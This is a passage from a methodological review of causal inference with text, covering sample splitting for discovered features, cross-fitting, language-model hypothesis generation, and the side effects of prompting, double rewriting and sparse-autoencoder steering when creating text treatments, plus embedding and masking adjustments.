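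### Three experiments on immigration

The team's own experiments show that following this rule can have drawbacks. Participants read about a 28-year-old foreign citizen convicted of entering the United States illegally. In the treated group's version, he had served two earlier prison sentences, one for a violent crime, and the authorities had deported him. In the control version, he had never been in prison. Participants said whether he should go to prison and why, and the researchers used a topic model to sort the reasons.

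The first experiment came from a telephone survey of 1,300 people in 2000, which asked only those who opposed prison for their reasons. This weakens the comparison, because if a criminal record turns some people in favour of prison, those who still oppose it are probably more lenient than those who oppose it for a man with no record. The team therefore ran a second experiment online in 2017 and asked all 1,299 participants to write at least two sentences.

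When labelling the topics in the second training set, the researchers tried to fit them into three categories they had chosen beforehand: prison, deportation and permission to stay. After applying the codebook to the test set, they realised that some labels were inaccurate and that participants had raised other considerations. The 2018 draft of the paper by Egami and colleagues illustrates the difficulty of labelling. It labels one topic "Prison, but depends on circumstances", but the most representative response came from somebody who didn't know how to judge the crime and wanted to hear arguments on both sides.

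Because the researchers had now seen the test set, revising the labels to suit it would have turned it into more training data. They instead recruited 1,094 new participants for a third experiment. This time, two team members labelled the topics separately, using only the training set, and agreed on a final version before applying it to the test set. The eleven topics included "More information needed" and "Depends on the circumstances". The researchers also moved an attention check to before the description of the man, so that the description could not affect who passed.

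In the third test set, people who read about a criminal record wrote more about deportation, maximum punishment and sending the man back. Those who read that he had no record more often wrote that he should be able to stay or that his punishment should depend on the circumstances. The other two experiments found effects in the same direction, which supports the direction of the effect, but the sizes aren't comparable because each experiment had its own categories. Some categories may also partly repeat information from the treatment. One topic was "Repeat offender, danger to society", and people are unlikely to call a man a repeat offender just after reading that he had never been in prison.

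### What a split costs

*Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (Fava, 2025) shows that using only a share π of the data for estimation multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1/π. With a half-and-half split, the variance doubles, so the standard error rises by about 41%. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting a given effect with its full sample would have about a 51% chance with half the sample.

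An uneven split can reduce this loss of precision. The study of consumer complaints used 90% of its texts for estimation, which raises the standard error by only 5% compared with using all of them. This makes sense only when the remaining 10% is enough for discovery. Choosing the split is hard because researchers have to do it before they know which features they will find, how common those features are or how large their effects might be.

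The features may also depend on how the sample is split. In the appendix to their 2018 draft, Egami and colleagues tested this on 13,246 posts from American political blogs. They repeatedly fitted a model with 20 topics to random samples of the posts and looked for the topics closest to "Obama" and "War" in the full collection. The results were reasonably stable with 5,000 posts and less so with 1,000. Some of the instability came from the algorithm's starting point and could be reduced with better software, but with 1,000 posts some of it seemed unavoidable.

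The differences between two versions of the complaint study are a less formal warning. The 2018 draft had eight features and found that detailed complaints were more likely to get a prompt response. The published version has five features and finds that detailed complaints are less likely to get one, although the words that define the "detailed" feature are much the same. One possible reason is that the draft had separate features for debt collection and the published version doesn't, so the "detailed" feature may now pick up some of the effect of complaining about a debt collector.

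Egami and colleagues argue that different splits can acceptably lead to different categories because there is no single correct codebook, just as one evaluation of a job-training scheme might measure wages and another wellbeing. This is a fair defence of a single split made honestly, but a researcher who can repeat the split until she likes the answer regains all the freedom the split was supposed to remove. She should therefore commit to one split in advance, for example by publishing the random seed, the number the software uses to generate it.

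### Why cross-fitting suits some tasks and not others

Cross-fitting makes fuller use of the data by including every observation in the evaluation. In the simplest form, the researcher splits the data into halves A and B, fits a model on A and evaluates it on B, fits another on B and evaluates it on A, and then averages the two results. The table uses Fava's formula for the large-sample variance.

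| Procedure | Increase in standard error | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| One half-and-half split | 41% | One fitted model |
| Average of ten half-and-half splits | 5% | Average over ten models |
| Two-fold cross-fitting | None | Average over two models |

In one application, Fava predicts which households in Ghana will be below the poverty line 13 years later. Models fitted on different halves of the data will differ a little, but each predicts poverty, so their average error is meaningful. Fava's proof requires the fitted models to converge as the sample grows, but not to any particular limit or at any particular rate. Even then, the usual confidence intervals can be too narrow for some purposes, such as comparing the accuracy of two models. *Cross-Fitting Under Nonregularity* (2026) gives another example, in which researchers use each half of an experiment to learn a rule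 for deciding whom to treat, and estimate the average value of the two rules.

The effects of discovered features are harder to average. Half A might yield "mentions an early repayment fee" and half B "uses contractions", and the mean of those two effects has no sensible interpretation. Even if both halves yield a feature about fees, the two versions may apply to different texts. Egami and colleagues add in their draft that a person who has studied half A will remember it when labelling half B, so the two rounds of discovery are not separate. They conclude that cross-fitting would require either strong assumptions about a true codebook or severe limits on how researchers discover one.

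Cross-fitting works better when each round estimates the same thing, such as whether two groups of texts differ at all. In *Large Language Models for Statistical Inference*, Ratkovic (2025) has a language model write passages into which each group's responses would fit. The model then calculates whether each response is more probable in passages based on its own group than in passages based on the other. Cross-fitting ensures that no response is compared with a passage based on itself. In experimental responses collected by Egami and colleagues, this method found a stronger treatment effect than their topic model had. Researchers can combine the rounds because all of them measure the same difference in probability, but they can't tell from that difference alone which themes changed.

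### Keeping each text on one side of the split

If several people read the same text, researchers should split the sample by text rather than by reader. Suppose ten people read each of the 200 loan answers, and the researcher randomly puts five of each answer's readers in the training set and five in the test set. One answer contains a frightening story about bailiffs, which makes its readers borrow less. In the training set, the algorithm may attribute this to another feature of the answer, such as a date. The answer's five readers in the test set saw the same story and also borrow less, so the test set seems to provide independent evidence that the date reduces borrowing.

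The error can be large. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that quirks of wording typically move the average response to a text by 4 points. A feature with no effect that occurs in 10 of the 200 answers will typically differ from the rest by about 1.3 points because of these quirks alone, and the largest difference among 40 such features will typically be about 3 points. If the discovery and test sets contain the same answers, that 3-point difference will reappear in the test set no matter how many readers there are. If the test set contains only new answers, their quirks are unrelated to those that led to the discovery, so we have no reason to expect the difference to recur.

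Near-copies of an answer should also stay in the same part of the sample, as should multiple responses from one person. The standard error has to reflect the number of different texts as well as the number of readers.

### A language model that proposes the differences

Language models can do much of the discovery. *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text* (Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal, 2025) proposes a procedure for experiments with text as the outcome. A language model generates hypotheses about how two groups of texts differ, and people test these hypotheses on held-out data.

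They begin by checking whether there is any difference to describe. The model reads the training texts, each labelled with its group, and guesses which group each test text belongs to. If the treatment had no effect on what people wrote, the guesses should do no better than chance. To judge this, the researchers shuffle the test texts' group labels many times and count how often the guesses fit the shuffled labels at least as well as the real ones. The p-value is

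(1 + number of shuffles that do at least as well) / (1 + number of shuffles).

This test is valid even if nobody understands how the model makes its guesses, provided the model has never had access to the real labels of the test texts. Those labels might be in its training data if the experiment was already public.

The model then proposes a few themes based on the training texts, with a scale for scoring each one. Researchers can drop or reword themes at this point. In an experiment on job training, for example, they might drop "mentions attending a training course", which would distinguish the groups but not show what the course achieved. Finally, a person scores each test text on every theme without knowing which group it came from, and the researchers compare the groups' average scores.

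Modarressi and colleagues insist on human scores because splitting the sample doesn't guarantee that the model's scores measure the theme named in the label. If the model also counts boats when scoring the theme "talks about cars," its scores could show a real, replicable difference between the groups that has nothing to do with cars. To save effort, people can score a random subset of the test texts and use those scores to correct the model's scores for the rest.

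The researchers tried the procedure on 200 abstracts of econometrics papers, half for training and half for testing. One researcher had sorted the abstracts by whether they matched his or her own research interests. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly classified 86% of the test abstracts, compared with 71% for always guessing the larger group, and none of 10,000 shuffles did better. Gemini proposed five themes, each scored from 0 to 3. The table shows the average score of the abstracts that matched the researcher's interests minus that of the others.

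| Theme | Human scores | Model's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Causal effects | +1.21 | +1.53 |
| New methods | +0.38 | +0.66 |
| Microeconomics | −0.34 | +0.17 |
| Finance and time series | −0.39 | −0.72 |
| Networks and auctions | −0.04 | −0.10 |

If the human scores are correct, the model exaggerated four of the differences and got the sign of the fifth wrong. Its written summary also described the interesting papers as more concerned with microeconomics. Modarressi and colleagues count the first four human-scored differences as statistically significant, but the one for microeconomics has a standard error of about 0.20, so it is not significant at the usual 5% level. The other three support the model's description, and the difference for causal effects is far too large to be chance.

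They also measured how completely the themes described the difference between the groups. A simple prediction from the human scores was right for 85% of the test abstracts, 14 points above the baseline. Gemini's unrestricted guesses were 15 points above it, so the simple prediction achieved 93% of Gemini's improvement. With only 100 test abstracts, the gap between 93% and 100% is a single abstract. This share was 67% with the model's own scores and 13% with a conventional topic model, which suggests that language models can be much better at discovery in small collections.

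The abstracts were not randomised, so this was a test of finding differences, not causal effects. The groups also differed by design, because a person had read the abstracts and sorted them. An experimental treatment may have a much subtler effect on what people write.

Language models also complicate preregistration, because the same prompt can produce different themes on another day or after the company updates the model. Modarressi and colleagues therefore recommend that a third party withhold the test data until the researchers have publicly archived the themes they will test. This lets the researchers revise their prompts during discovery and lets others check the result without reproducing the model's output.

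### Confounded features pass the test

When text is the outcome, the researcher randomises the treatment directly, so a difference between the groups' coded responses in the test set is an effect of the treatment. When text is the treatment, she randomises whole texts rather than the feature she has discovered. Splitting the sample still guards against chance patterns, but the feature's effect may be aliased with the effects of other features of the texts.

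In the earlier example, the £300 difference that came from warnings rather than the term "APR" would reappear in the test set. If its standard error is £100, "APR" will appear to have a statistically significant effect about 85% of the time. With four times as much data, the standard error falls to £50, and the mistaken result will be significant almost every time.

Egami and colleagues keep Fong and Grimmer's condition about unmeasured treatments as a separate assumption. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* finds substantial bias in simple estimates from text experiments.

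## Changing one feature of AI-generated text without changing others

To test whether the term "APR" has an effect of its own, a researcher needs answers about loans that differ only in that term. Language models seem to make this easy, because within minutes they can write the many versions of a message that Fong and Grimmer recommend. For *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) paid roughly $60 to have OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice each.

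A model asked to change one feature of a text usually changes others too, and often the same ones each time. Suppose a model writes 1,000 pairs of answers about loans, each with one confident and one tentative version, and readers rate from 0 to 100 how likely they are to follow the advice. The confident versions score 4 points higher on average, but they also contain two extra factual claims each, and each claim raises the score by 1.5 points. The extra claims therefore account for 3 of the 4 points, leaving only 1 for confidence.

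Researchers have three main ways to vary a feature with a language model.

| Method | What the researcher does | What else tends to change |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Asks for a confident answer | Content, detail and related styles, because each answer is new |
| Rewriting | Asks the model to make an existing answer more confident | Spelling, formatting, length and sometimes facts |
| Steering | Alters the model's internal activity as it writes | Amount of explanation, relevance to the topic and fluency |

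### Asking for a style

The simplest method is to add "be confident" to the model's instructions, but asking for one style often changes others.

*Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (Cho, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured how asking a model for one style changes other styles in its answers. It covered 13 styles that researchers often request, including friendly, expert and empathetic. Eight models answered the same messages with and without an instruction to adopt each style. The researchers asked for about the same number of words in every version, so length differed little. Another language model then judged which answer in each pair showed more of each style.

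If an instruction affected only the requested style, the styled answers would win about 50% of the comparisons on the other twelve styles. Instead, their win rates differed from 50% by an average of 16.6 percentage points. Some of this is because the styles overlap in meaning, as an answer that sounds more expert will usually also sound more professional. Conflicts between styles are more informative, such as when asking for friendliness in everyday conversations made the answers of six of the eight models seem less professional. Llama 3.1 8B's friendly answers won only 37.6% of 500 comparisons on professionalism.

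The researchers tried to restore the lost style with further instructions, steering and two kinds of extra training. These methods often helped, but they commonly weakened the style the original instruction asked for. One likely reason is that the same words express several styles at once. If a joke makes an answer both friendlier and less professional, removing it makes the answer more professional but also less friendly.

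### Rewriting a text twice

Asking a model to rewrite an existing answer keeps more of the text the same than asking it to write a new one. The prompt can also list what must not change. In *VoirDire* (2026), the prompt for shortening reviews includes the line "Keep every fact, number, name and claim", and the researchers set limits on length and on how many words the two versions share.

Models still make changes that nobody requested. Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o to change one feature of a text and nothing else, and it nearly always corrected spelling mistakes as well. Comparing the originals with the rewrites would then mix the effect of the feature with the effect of correct spelling.

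Their solution is to have the model rewrite the text again, back to its original state, and compare the two rewrites. If y is a tentative answer, Re(y, 1) is its confident rewrite and R is the score, the estimated effect for that answer is

R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).

The model has processed both texts in this comparison, so both have correct spelling. If the original answer was confident, the procedure runs in reverse.

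Reber and colleagues tested this on reward models, which score answers as a stand-in for human preferences when companies train chatbots. They added spelling mistakes only to film reviews that began with a vowel. Spelling mistakes affect the score, but an opening vowel should not. One misspelt review scored −7.6. Its first rewrite, which began with a consonant, scored −5.6, and so did the second, which began with a vowel again. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly gives zero. Over the whole collection, the error from single rewrites grew as the researchers added more mistakes, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed near zero.

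For real reward models, simply comparing long answers with short ones suggested a much larger effect of length than double rewriting did. Some of these models' apparent preference for long answers may therefore come from other features of those answers.

Reber and colleagues prove that the method works under two assumptions. The model's unrequested changes must follow the same pattern in both directions, and they must affect the score by the same amount whether or not the text has the feature. The first assumption is doubtful when the feature is confidence. The table shows the invented example applied to answers that start out tentative, with 1 point for confidence and 1.5 points for each claim.

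| What the model does to the facts | Rewrite minus original | Confident rewrite minus second rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them alone | 1 | 1 |
| Adds two claims the first time and keeps them | 4 | 1 |
| Adds two claims for confidence and removes them for tentativeness | 4 | 4 |
| Adds two new claims every time | 4 | −2 |

The correction works in the second row. The third row is quite plausible, because a model may support a confident answer with facts and replace those facts with hedges in a tentative one. Both comparisons then give 4, and a researcher could easily mistake their agreement for confirmation. In the last row, the corrected result has the wrong sign.

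Some features don't make sense in some texts. For example, one chatbot reply asked whether the user wanted to fold clothes so that they were always the same size. GPT-4o rewrote the reply to be positive and then negative again, which produced the phrase "annoyingly the same size". *RewardExplainer* (2026) therefore checks whether a feature applies to an answer before a model adds or removes it.

Reber and colleagues did not test how people respond to the texts. An experiment with people could use the same design by randomly assigning each reader to the first or second rewrite, but the two assumptions would have to hold for human responses.

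### Steering with a sparse autoencoder

*Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, by Feldman, Venugopal, Spiess and Feder, describes a procedure for creating treatments by steering. The procedure finds features inside a language model that relate to a concept, strengthens one of them while the model writes, and scores the resulting texts.

A language model represents every token at each layer as a long list of numbers called activations. A single number rarely corresponds to one idea, because the model uses the same numbers in different combinations to represent many ideas. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that converts the activations into a much longer list of numbers, most of which are zero for any given token. Each entry in this list is a feature, and people can often tell what it represents by reading texts in which its value is high.

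The autoencoder has two steps:

z = s(W₁a + b₁) and â = W₂z + b₂.

Here a is the list of activations, z is the list of features, and â is an attempt to rebuild the activations from the features. W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are learned numbers, and s is a function that sets most features to zero. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) gives the quantity that training minimises as

‖a − â‖² + λ‖z‖₀.

The first term penalises information lost in rebuilding the activations. The second counts the nonzero features, and λ sets the weight of that count. Each feature's column in W₂ is the direction in which that feature moves the activations.

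Feldman and colleagues looked for features in three labelled collections: comments at Californian council meetings (civil or uncivil), American political advertisements (Democratic or Republican), and Reddit comments (supportive of an out-group or discriminatory). They removed features that represented formatting, occurred too widely or never varied. They then kept the features whose average values differed most between the two labels, and used regressions to find which consistently helped predict the label. Finally, they read short descriptions of the best candidates and chose by hand. One feature represented insults and another Marxism.

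To steer the model, they add a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations as the model writes:

a′ = a + α‖a‖w.

Here w is the feature's column in W₂, α is the steering strength, and ‖a‖ is the length of the activation vector. Multiplying by ‖a‖ makes the push proportional to the length of the activation vector. If w has length 1, the activation vector has length 50, and α is 0.2, the push has length 10.

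Each model replied to the original texts as a council member, a voter or a forum user, rather than rewriting them. The researchers sampled 300 texts from each collection and tested three models, with three layers per model and three features per layer. They used 25 strengths from 0 to 1.2 for each feature, which produced 607,500 replies in total.

### Scoring intensity and coherence

A higher steering strength doesn't guarantee that the reply contains more of the feature, so Feldman and colleagues measure the feature's intensity in the finished text. They calculate the cosine similarity between w and the model's activations for each token, then average the results. Cosine similarity runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction.

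A feature gets a good intensity score if this average changes steadily with α. The researchers fit a straight line to the averages and calculate

intensity score = |slope| × range / average distance from the line.

Suppose the line's slope is 0.1 and intensity varies over a range of 0.12. If the points are typically 0.01 from the line, the score is 0.1 × 0.12 / 0.01 = 1.2. If they are typically 0.03 from it, the score is 0.4.

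The researchers used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to rate each reply's coherence from 0 (unusable) to 3 (fluent and relevant). They multiplied a feature's average coherence by its intensity score to get a combined score. The table shows averages by layer, excluding invalid replies.

| Model and layer | Intensity | Coherence | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, early | 0.44 | 2.59 | 1.16 |
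| Gemma 2 9B, middle | 1.71 | 2.41 | 4.20 |
| Gemma 2 9B, late | 0.92 | 2.51 | 2.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, early | 0.81 | 2.33 | 1.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, middle | 1.47 | 2.29 | 3.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, late | 0.80 | 2.54 | 1.98 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, early | 0.37 | 2.51 | 0.94 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, middle | 1.71 | 2.25 | 3.96 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, late | 1.45 | 2.43 | 3.27 |

The middle layers did best because their features responded most steadily to steering. But these layers also had the lowest coherence in all three models, although the differences were small.

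Neither score measures whether other features of the text have changed. Feldman and colleagues argue that a steady response makes such changes less likely, but they told the coherence judge to ignore tone and sentiment, so a fluent reply that argues the opposite side could still receive the top coherence score.

In one of their examples, a resident asks the council to ban leaf blowers, and the researchers steer the model's reply towards insults. At a steering strength of 0, the reply supports the ban. At 0.2, it politely argues against the ban and suggests electric models, although the measured intensity of insults has hardly changed, from −0.016 to −0.010. At 0.5, the intensity reaches 0.059, and the reply insults the speaker but barely makes sense. These are single replies, so the change of position could be chance, but an experiment that compared the first reply with the last would measure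 the combined effect of insults, a different position and poor writing.

### How steering fails

Feldman and colleagues plot how the intensity of three features changes with steering strength. One rises steadily. Another doesn't respond at first and then jumps, so researchers would struggle to produce a moderate version. The third hardly changes. An experiment with that feature would probably find no effect on readers, but only because the two groups had received nearly the same treatment.

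One reason for a weak response is that a feature can detect a concept in the model's input without producing it in the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a feature that is active on the word "primary". Moderate steering with it had no clear effect, and strong steering made the model repeat the word "school". By contrast, steering with a feature for hair produced a sensible sentence about a girl's messy hair at the right strength, and only repetition when the strength was too high.

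Arad and colleagues therefore test each feature by steering the model for one step from a neutral prompt and checking whether related words become more likely. Keeping only features that passed this test raised the steering score, on a scale from 0 to 2, from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer of Gemma 2 9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another. Prompting the model instead of steering it scored about 1.07 in an earlier benchmark. Feldman and colleagues choose candidate features by how well those features distinguish existing texts, so they could use this test to discard ineffective ones before generating thousands of replies.

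The right strength also varies between features. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that features with many similar neighbours respond at much lower strengths than isolated ones. Researchers therefore can't assume that the same value of α changes two features by the same amount.

Steering that changes the intended feature can damage the rest of the text. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steered texts had an average relevance score of 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two kinds of prompting. Their coherence score was 49.3, compared with about 88 for prompting. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two versions of Gemma 2. No steering method expressed the requested concept more strongly than the main prompting method without causing more side effects overall. These included losses in fluency, knowledge and mathematical ability,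 so we can't tell from the comparison which method would best preserve the number of claims in a loan answer.

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards one behaviour at a time and had another model score the replies on 67 behaviours. Steering towards one behaviour changed 22 to 33 others on average, depending on the model. The typical detectable change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, whereas steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points.

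A single pattern explained about 64% of the variation in these effects, with steering tending to make replies either more elaborate, with more explanation and initiative, or terser. This is a serious problem for a study of confidence, because the steered answers may well explain more or less than the others. Side effects can also be asymmetric. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made replies disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough.

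These studies used fairly small models, and the side effects may differ in larger ones. Steering also requires access to a model's internal workings, so outside researchers can't use it on closed commercial chatbots. Steering's main advantage is that researchers can adjust its strength in small steps, which is hard to do with an instruction.

### The isolated effect of a feature

If the texts still differ in other ways, researchers can try to correct for this in the analysis. Lin and colleagues distinguish a feature's isolated effect from its natural effect, which includes the effects of whatever usually accompanies the feature. In the loan example, the isolated effect of confidence is 1 point and the natural effect is 4 points.

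Their estimator of the isolated effect combines a model that predicts readers' responses with weights that make the rest of the text similar in the two groups. The estimate is unbiased if either the predictions or the weights are correct. Both depend on a summary of the rest of the text, such as an embedding.

A more detailed summary usually gives better predictions, which Lin and colleagues call fidelity. But it also makes it easier to tell from the rest of a text whether the feature is present, which reduces overlap.

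Lin and colleagues also limit how large the error from omitted features can be:

|bias| ≤ σ × ν × C_Y × C_D.

σ is the typical error in predicting responses, and ν increases as the weights become more extreme. C_Y and C_D describe how much the omitted features would improve the predictions and the weights. The researcher has to choose plausible values for them.

They define the robustness value as the size of the estimate divided by σ × ν. If the estimate is 4 points, σ is 20 and ν is 2, the robustness value is 0.1, and omitted features could reverse the sign of the effect only if C_Y × C_D exceeded 0.1. If poor overlap raised ν to 8, the threshold would fall to 0.025.

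The evidence that the estimator works is encouraging but limited. In a test on Amazon reviews, Lin and colleagues generated the outcome from ten categories of words. Their estimates of one category's effect approached the true value as they adjusted for more of the other nine. The test was favourable because those nine categories contained all the confounding.

They also used Reddit posts to compare two weight-loss drugs, with a clinical trial as the benchmark. Most estimates agreed with the trial about which drug worked better, but every 95% confidence interval included zero. The posts recorded which drug people took and whether they lost weight, so this test did not measure how wording affects readers.

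### Checks before showing texts to people

Checking the texts first takes much less work than redoing an experiment after finding a flaw in them. In the most useful check, people code the features that were supposed to stay the same, such as factual claims, caveats and the loan recommended, without knowing which version they are reading.

The sample has to be large enough to rule out differences that could meaningfully bias the result. Suppose the number of claims has a standard deviation of 2 across answers. If coders read 50 confident and 50 tentative answers and find no average difference, the 95% confidence interval still extends about 0.8 claims either way. At 1.5 points per claim, a difference of that size could bias the result by 1.2 points, more than the whole effect of confidence. With 800 answers of each kind, the possible bias falls to about 0.3 points.

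Several people should code the same texts, because a high average can hide disagreement. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), annotators judged 81.8% of rewritten claims consistent with the originals, but their agreement had a kappa of only 0.25, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For steered texts, coders should also rate the intended feature and readability at each steering strength. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) had people rate emotional intensity and comprehensibility from 0 to 7 at eight strengths. Researchers can use such ratings to find a strength at which readers notice the feature and can still follow the text.

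Text length is easy to compare, and accounting for it can change a conclusion. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) compared AI-written patient descriptions produced with different prompts. The difference in the patient's sense of current threat fell from 0.27 to 0.03 standard deviations when the researchers compared descriptions of similar length. Other differences remained large.

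Texts of equal length can still differ in content. Cho and colleagues found side effects even after controlling length, and length explained at most 19% of the side effects in Ong and colleagues' study. A model that has to lengthen a tentative answer may do so by adding claims.

Researchers should also read the pairs with the largest differences in length, the texts with the highest and lowest feature scores, and the texts that coders found hardest to follow, because averages can hide rare but serious errors. If 5% of the confident answers recommend a different loan and this raises their scores by 20 points, the average rises by 1 point, as much as the true effect of confidence. Researchers should set the rules for discarding texts before readers see any texts, and discard both versions of a pair when either one fails. If they discard only the faulty confident answers, the remaining confident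 and tentative answers may no longer be about the same loans.

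## Adjusting for the rest of the text

Checks like these reduce the other differences between confident and tentative answers but rarely remove them all. The researcher can adjust for the differences she has coded, such as the number of claims, and use an embedding of the whole text to adjust for the rest. The embedding should contain the confounders, including those she hasn't identified. But it usually also contains the treatment, which is how confident the answer is, so she can't find confident and tentative answers with similar embeddings to compare.

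Suppose, as before, that confidence raises readers' scores by 1 point and each factual claim raises them by 1.5. Half the answers are confident. Two extra claims appear in 80% of the confident answers and 20% of the tentative ones. Every tentative answer contains hedging words such as "might", and no confident answer does.

| What the analyst adjusts for | Propensity scores | Estimated effect of confidence |
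|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 for every answer | 2.8 points |
| Extra claims | 0.8 with them, 0.2 without | 1 point |
| Extra claims and hedging words | 0 or 1 | None, because answers alike in both never differ in confidence |

The first row applies when the embedding is too weak to capture the claims, and the last row applies when it is strong enough to capture every word.

Software rarely warns researchers when the data can't support an estimate, and the number it returns looks like any other estimate. A regression extrapolates, using tentative answers to predict outcomes for very different confident answers. Weighting methods divide by the propensity score, so a confident answer with a propensity score of 0.01 counts as 100 answers.

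### A limit on the number of comparable texts

In *The Confounder Trap*, Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky prove how severe the loss of overlap must be. Let e be a text's propensity score given its representation, and let R be the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve when predicting the treatment from that representation. For any a between 0 and ½,

P(a ≤ e ≤ 1 − a) ≤ R / a.

If a text's score lies between a and 1 − a, even the best guess about its group is wrong with probability at least a. If a share p of the texts lies in that range, R is at least p × a, so p can't exceed R/a. With R = 0.01 and a = 0.1, at most 10% of the texts have scores between 0.1 and 0.9. For the other 90% or more, the data contain few or no comparable texts from the other group.

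Nobody observes R directly, but any classifier's true error rate is at least R. So if a classifier correctly classifies 99% of a large set of new texts, R is about 0.01 or less.

A low error rate is a bad sign, but a high one isn't always good. In the loan example, someone who knew only whether an answer had extra claims would guess its group wrongly 20% of the time. A representation with an error rate of 1% must therefore contain more than the claims, and one with an error rate of 50% must leave them out. In a real study, the researcher doesn't know what error rate the true confounders would give, so she can't aim for it.

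### Residualising the embedding

*Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* proposes removing the treatment from the embedding before adjusting for the embedding. Feldman and colleagues predict each number in the embedding from the treatment, then subtract the prediction from the actual value. When the treatment is either on or off, the prediction is roughly the average for the text's group, so after the subtraction both groups have about the same average on every number. A simpler version drops the embedding's first principal component, which is the direction along which the texts differ most.

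Their bound on the remaining bias depends on two quantities. Among texts with the same control variables, δ is the distance between the off-target features of texts with and without the treatment. L is the most that the average response can change per unit of that distance. If enough variation in the treatment remains, then

|bias| ≤ 2Lδ.

The bound has a factor of 2 because each of the two average potential outcomes can be wrong by up to Lδ. In the loan example, L is 1.5 points per claim. Without adjustment, the groups differ by 1.2 claims on average, so the bound is 3.6 points. The actual bias is 1.8 points. An adjustment that narrowed the gap to 0.1 claims would limit the bias to 0.3 points.

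The bound applies to any control variables, so it doesn't show that residualising makes δ small. Researchers can't check whether it does, because they don't observe the off-target features separately.

Feldman and colleagues tested the method on their steered replies. They compared the fifth of replies with the highest measured intensity of the target feature to the fifth with the lowest. The original embeddings predicted almost perfectly which group a reply belonged to, and the residualised ones were less accurate. They then simulated outcomes with a true average effect of 5, using many formulas, datasets and embedding models. Estimates that adjusted for the residualised embeddings were much less biased than those that adjusted for the originals.

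The simulations support residualising less strongly than they seem to. No people responded to the texts. The researchers generated the outcomes from the residualised embeddings, so the analysis adjusted for the same variables that had produced the outcomes. Those variables had roughly the same average in both groups, so there was little confounding to remove. The simulations show that residualising avoids the damage caused by lost overlap, but they barely test whether it deals with side effects of steering.

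The loan example suggests that it may not. Confident answers average 1.6 extra claims and tentative ones 0.4. Subtracting each group's average leaves both groups with an average of zero, so a linear adjustment can't attribute any of the difference in scores to the claims, and the estimate stays at 2.8. A more flexible method loses overlap again, because confident answers now have values of 0.4 or −1.6 and tentative ones have −0.4 or 1.6, so the value alone identifies the group.

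Real embeddings are less tidy than this, but they have the same problem. In a steering study, the confounders are whatever changes along with the target feature, and residualising subtracts those changes too. The simpler version, dropping the first principal component, has the same weakness. Feldman and colleagues suggest it when a feature responds well to steering, because that component then tends to contain most of the information about the treatment. If steering makes answers both more confident and longer, the component may well contain both changes.

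### Masking the words that define the treatment

Neubrander and colleagues remove the treatment from the text rather than from the embedding. For example, if a tentative answer is defined by its hedging words, the researchers hide those words before a model learns to represent the text. The method assumes that the remaining text gives no further information about the treatment once the confounders are known. Under this assumption, they prove that the propensity scores stay within the range that the true confounders would give, which is 0.2 to 0.8 in the loan example.

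They first tested this on simulated documents made of topics, with a true effect of 0.5. They also tried concept erasure with LEACE, which changes a representation so that no linear classifier can predict the treatment from it. The table shows averages over 1,000 simulations. A propensity score is extreme if it is below 0.1 or above 0.9.

| Adjustment | Bias when weighting | Bias with outcome regression | Documents with extreme scores |
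|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.110 | 0.110 | not applicable |
| All topics | 0.090 | 0.019 | 99.98% |
| All topics after concept erasure | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.02% |
| Topics from masked documents | 0.009 | 0.009 | 1.7% |

Concept erasure produced the propensity scores with the best overlap but removed none of the bias, so good overlap is not evidence that an adjustment has worked. Outcome regression on all the topics did fairly well without overlap because the simulated outcomes followed a linear formula, which made extrapolation safe. Researchers can't assume that real readers' outcomes will follow one.

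Deleting the treatment words suits methods that ignore word order. For language models, Neubrander and colleagues replace each treatment word with a placeholder, which keeps the rest of the sentence intact. They train the small model DistilBERT on the masked texts to predict the outcome, the treatment and some ordinary words that have also been hidden. They add a penalty when propensity scores fall outside the range from 0.1 to 0.9.

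The model is trained only on masked text but estimates the effect from the original texts, because the placeholders can themselves reveal the treatment. If tentative answers have three placeholders and confident ones have none, a model can identify the treatment by counting them. The model couldn't have learned to predict the treatment from the hidden words, because it never saw them in training. The proof for deleted words doesn't extend to this version, so the researchers have to rely on checking the propensity scores.

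The test used real Amazon reviews of about 13,500 products, with positive or negative wording as the treatment and simulated outcomes. The table shows the absolute value of the average error.

| Outcome and confounding | No adjustment | Masking and penalty | Masking only | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, weak | 0.151 | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.098 |
| Yes or no, strong | 0.235 | 0.100 | 0.052 | 0.144 |
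| Numerical, weak | 0.606 | 0.043 | 0.033 | 0.037 |
| Numerical, strong | 1.060 | 0.067 | 0.160 | 0.152 |

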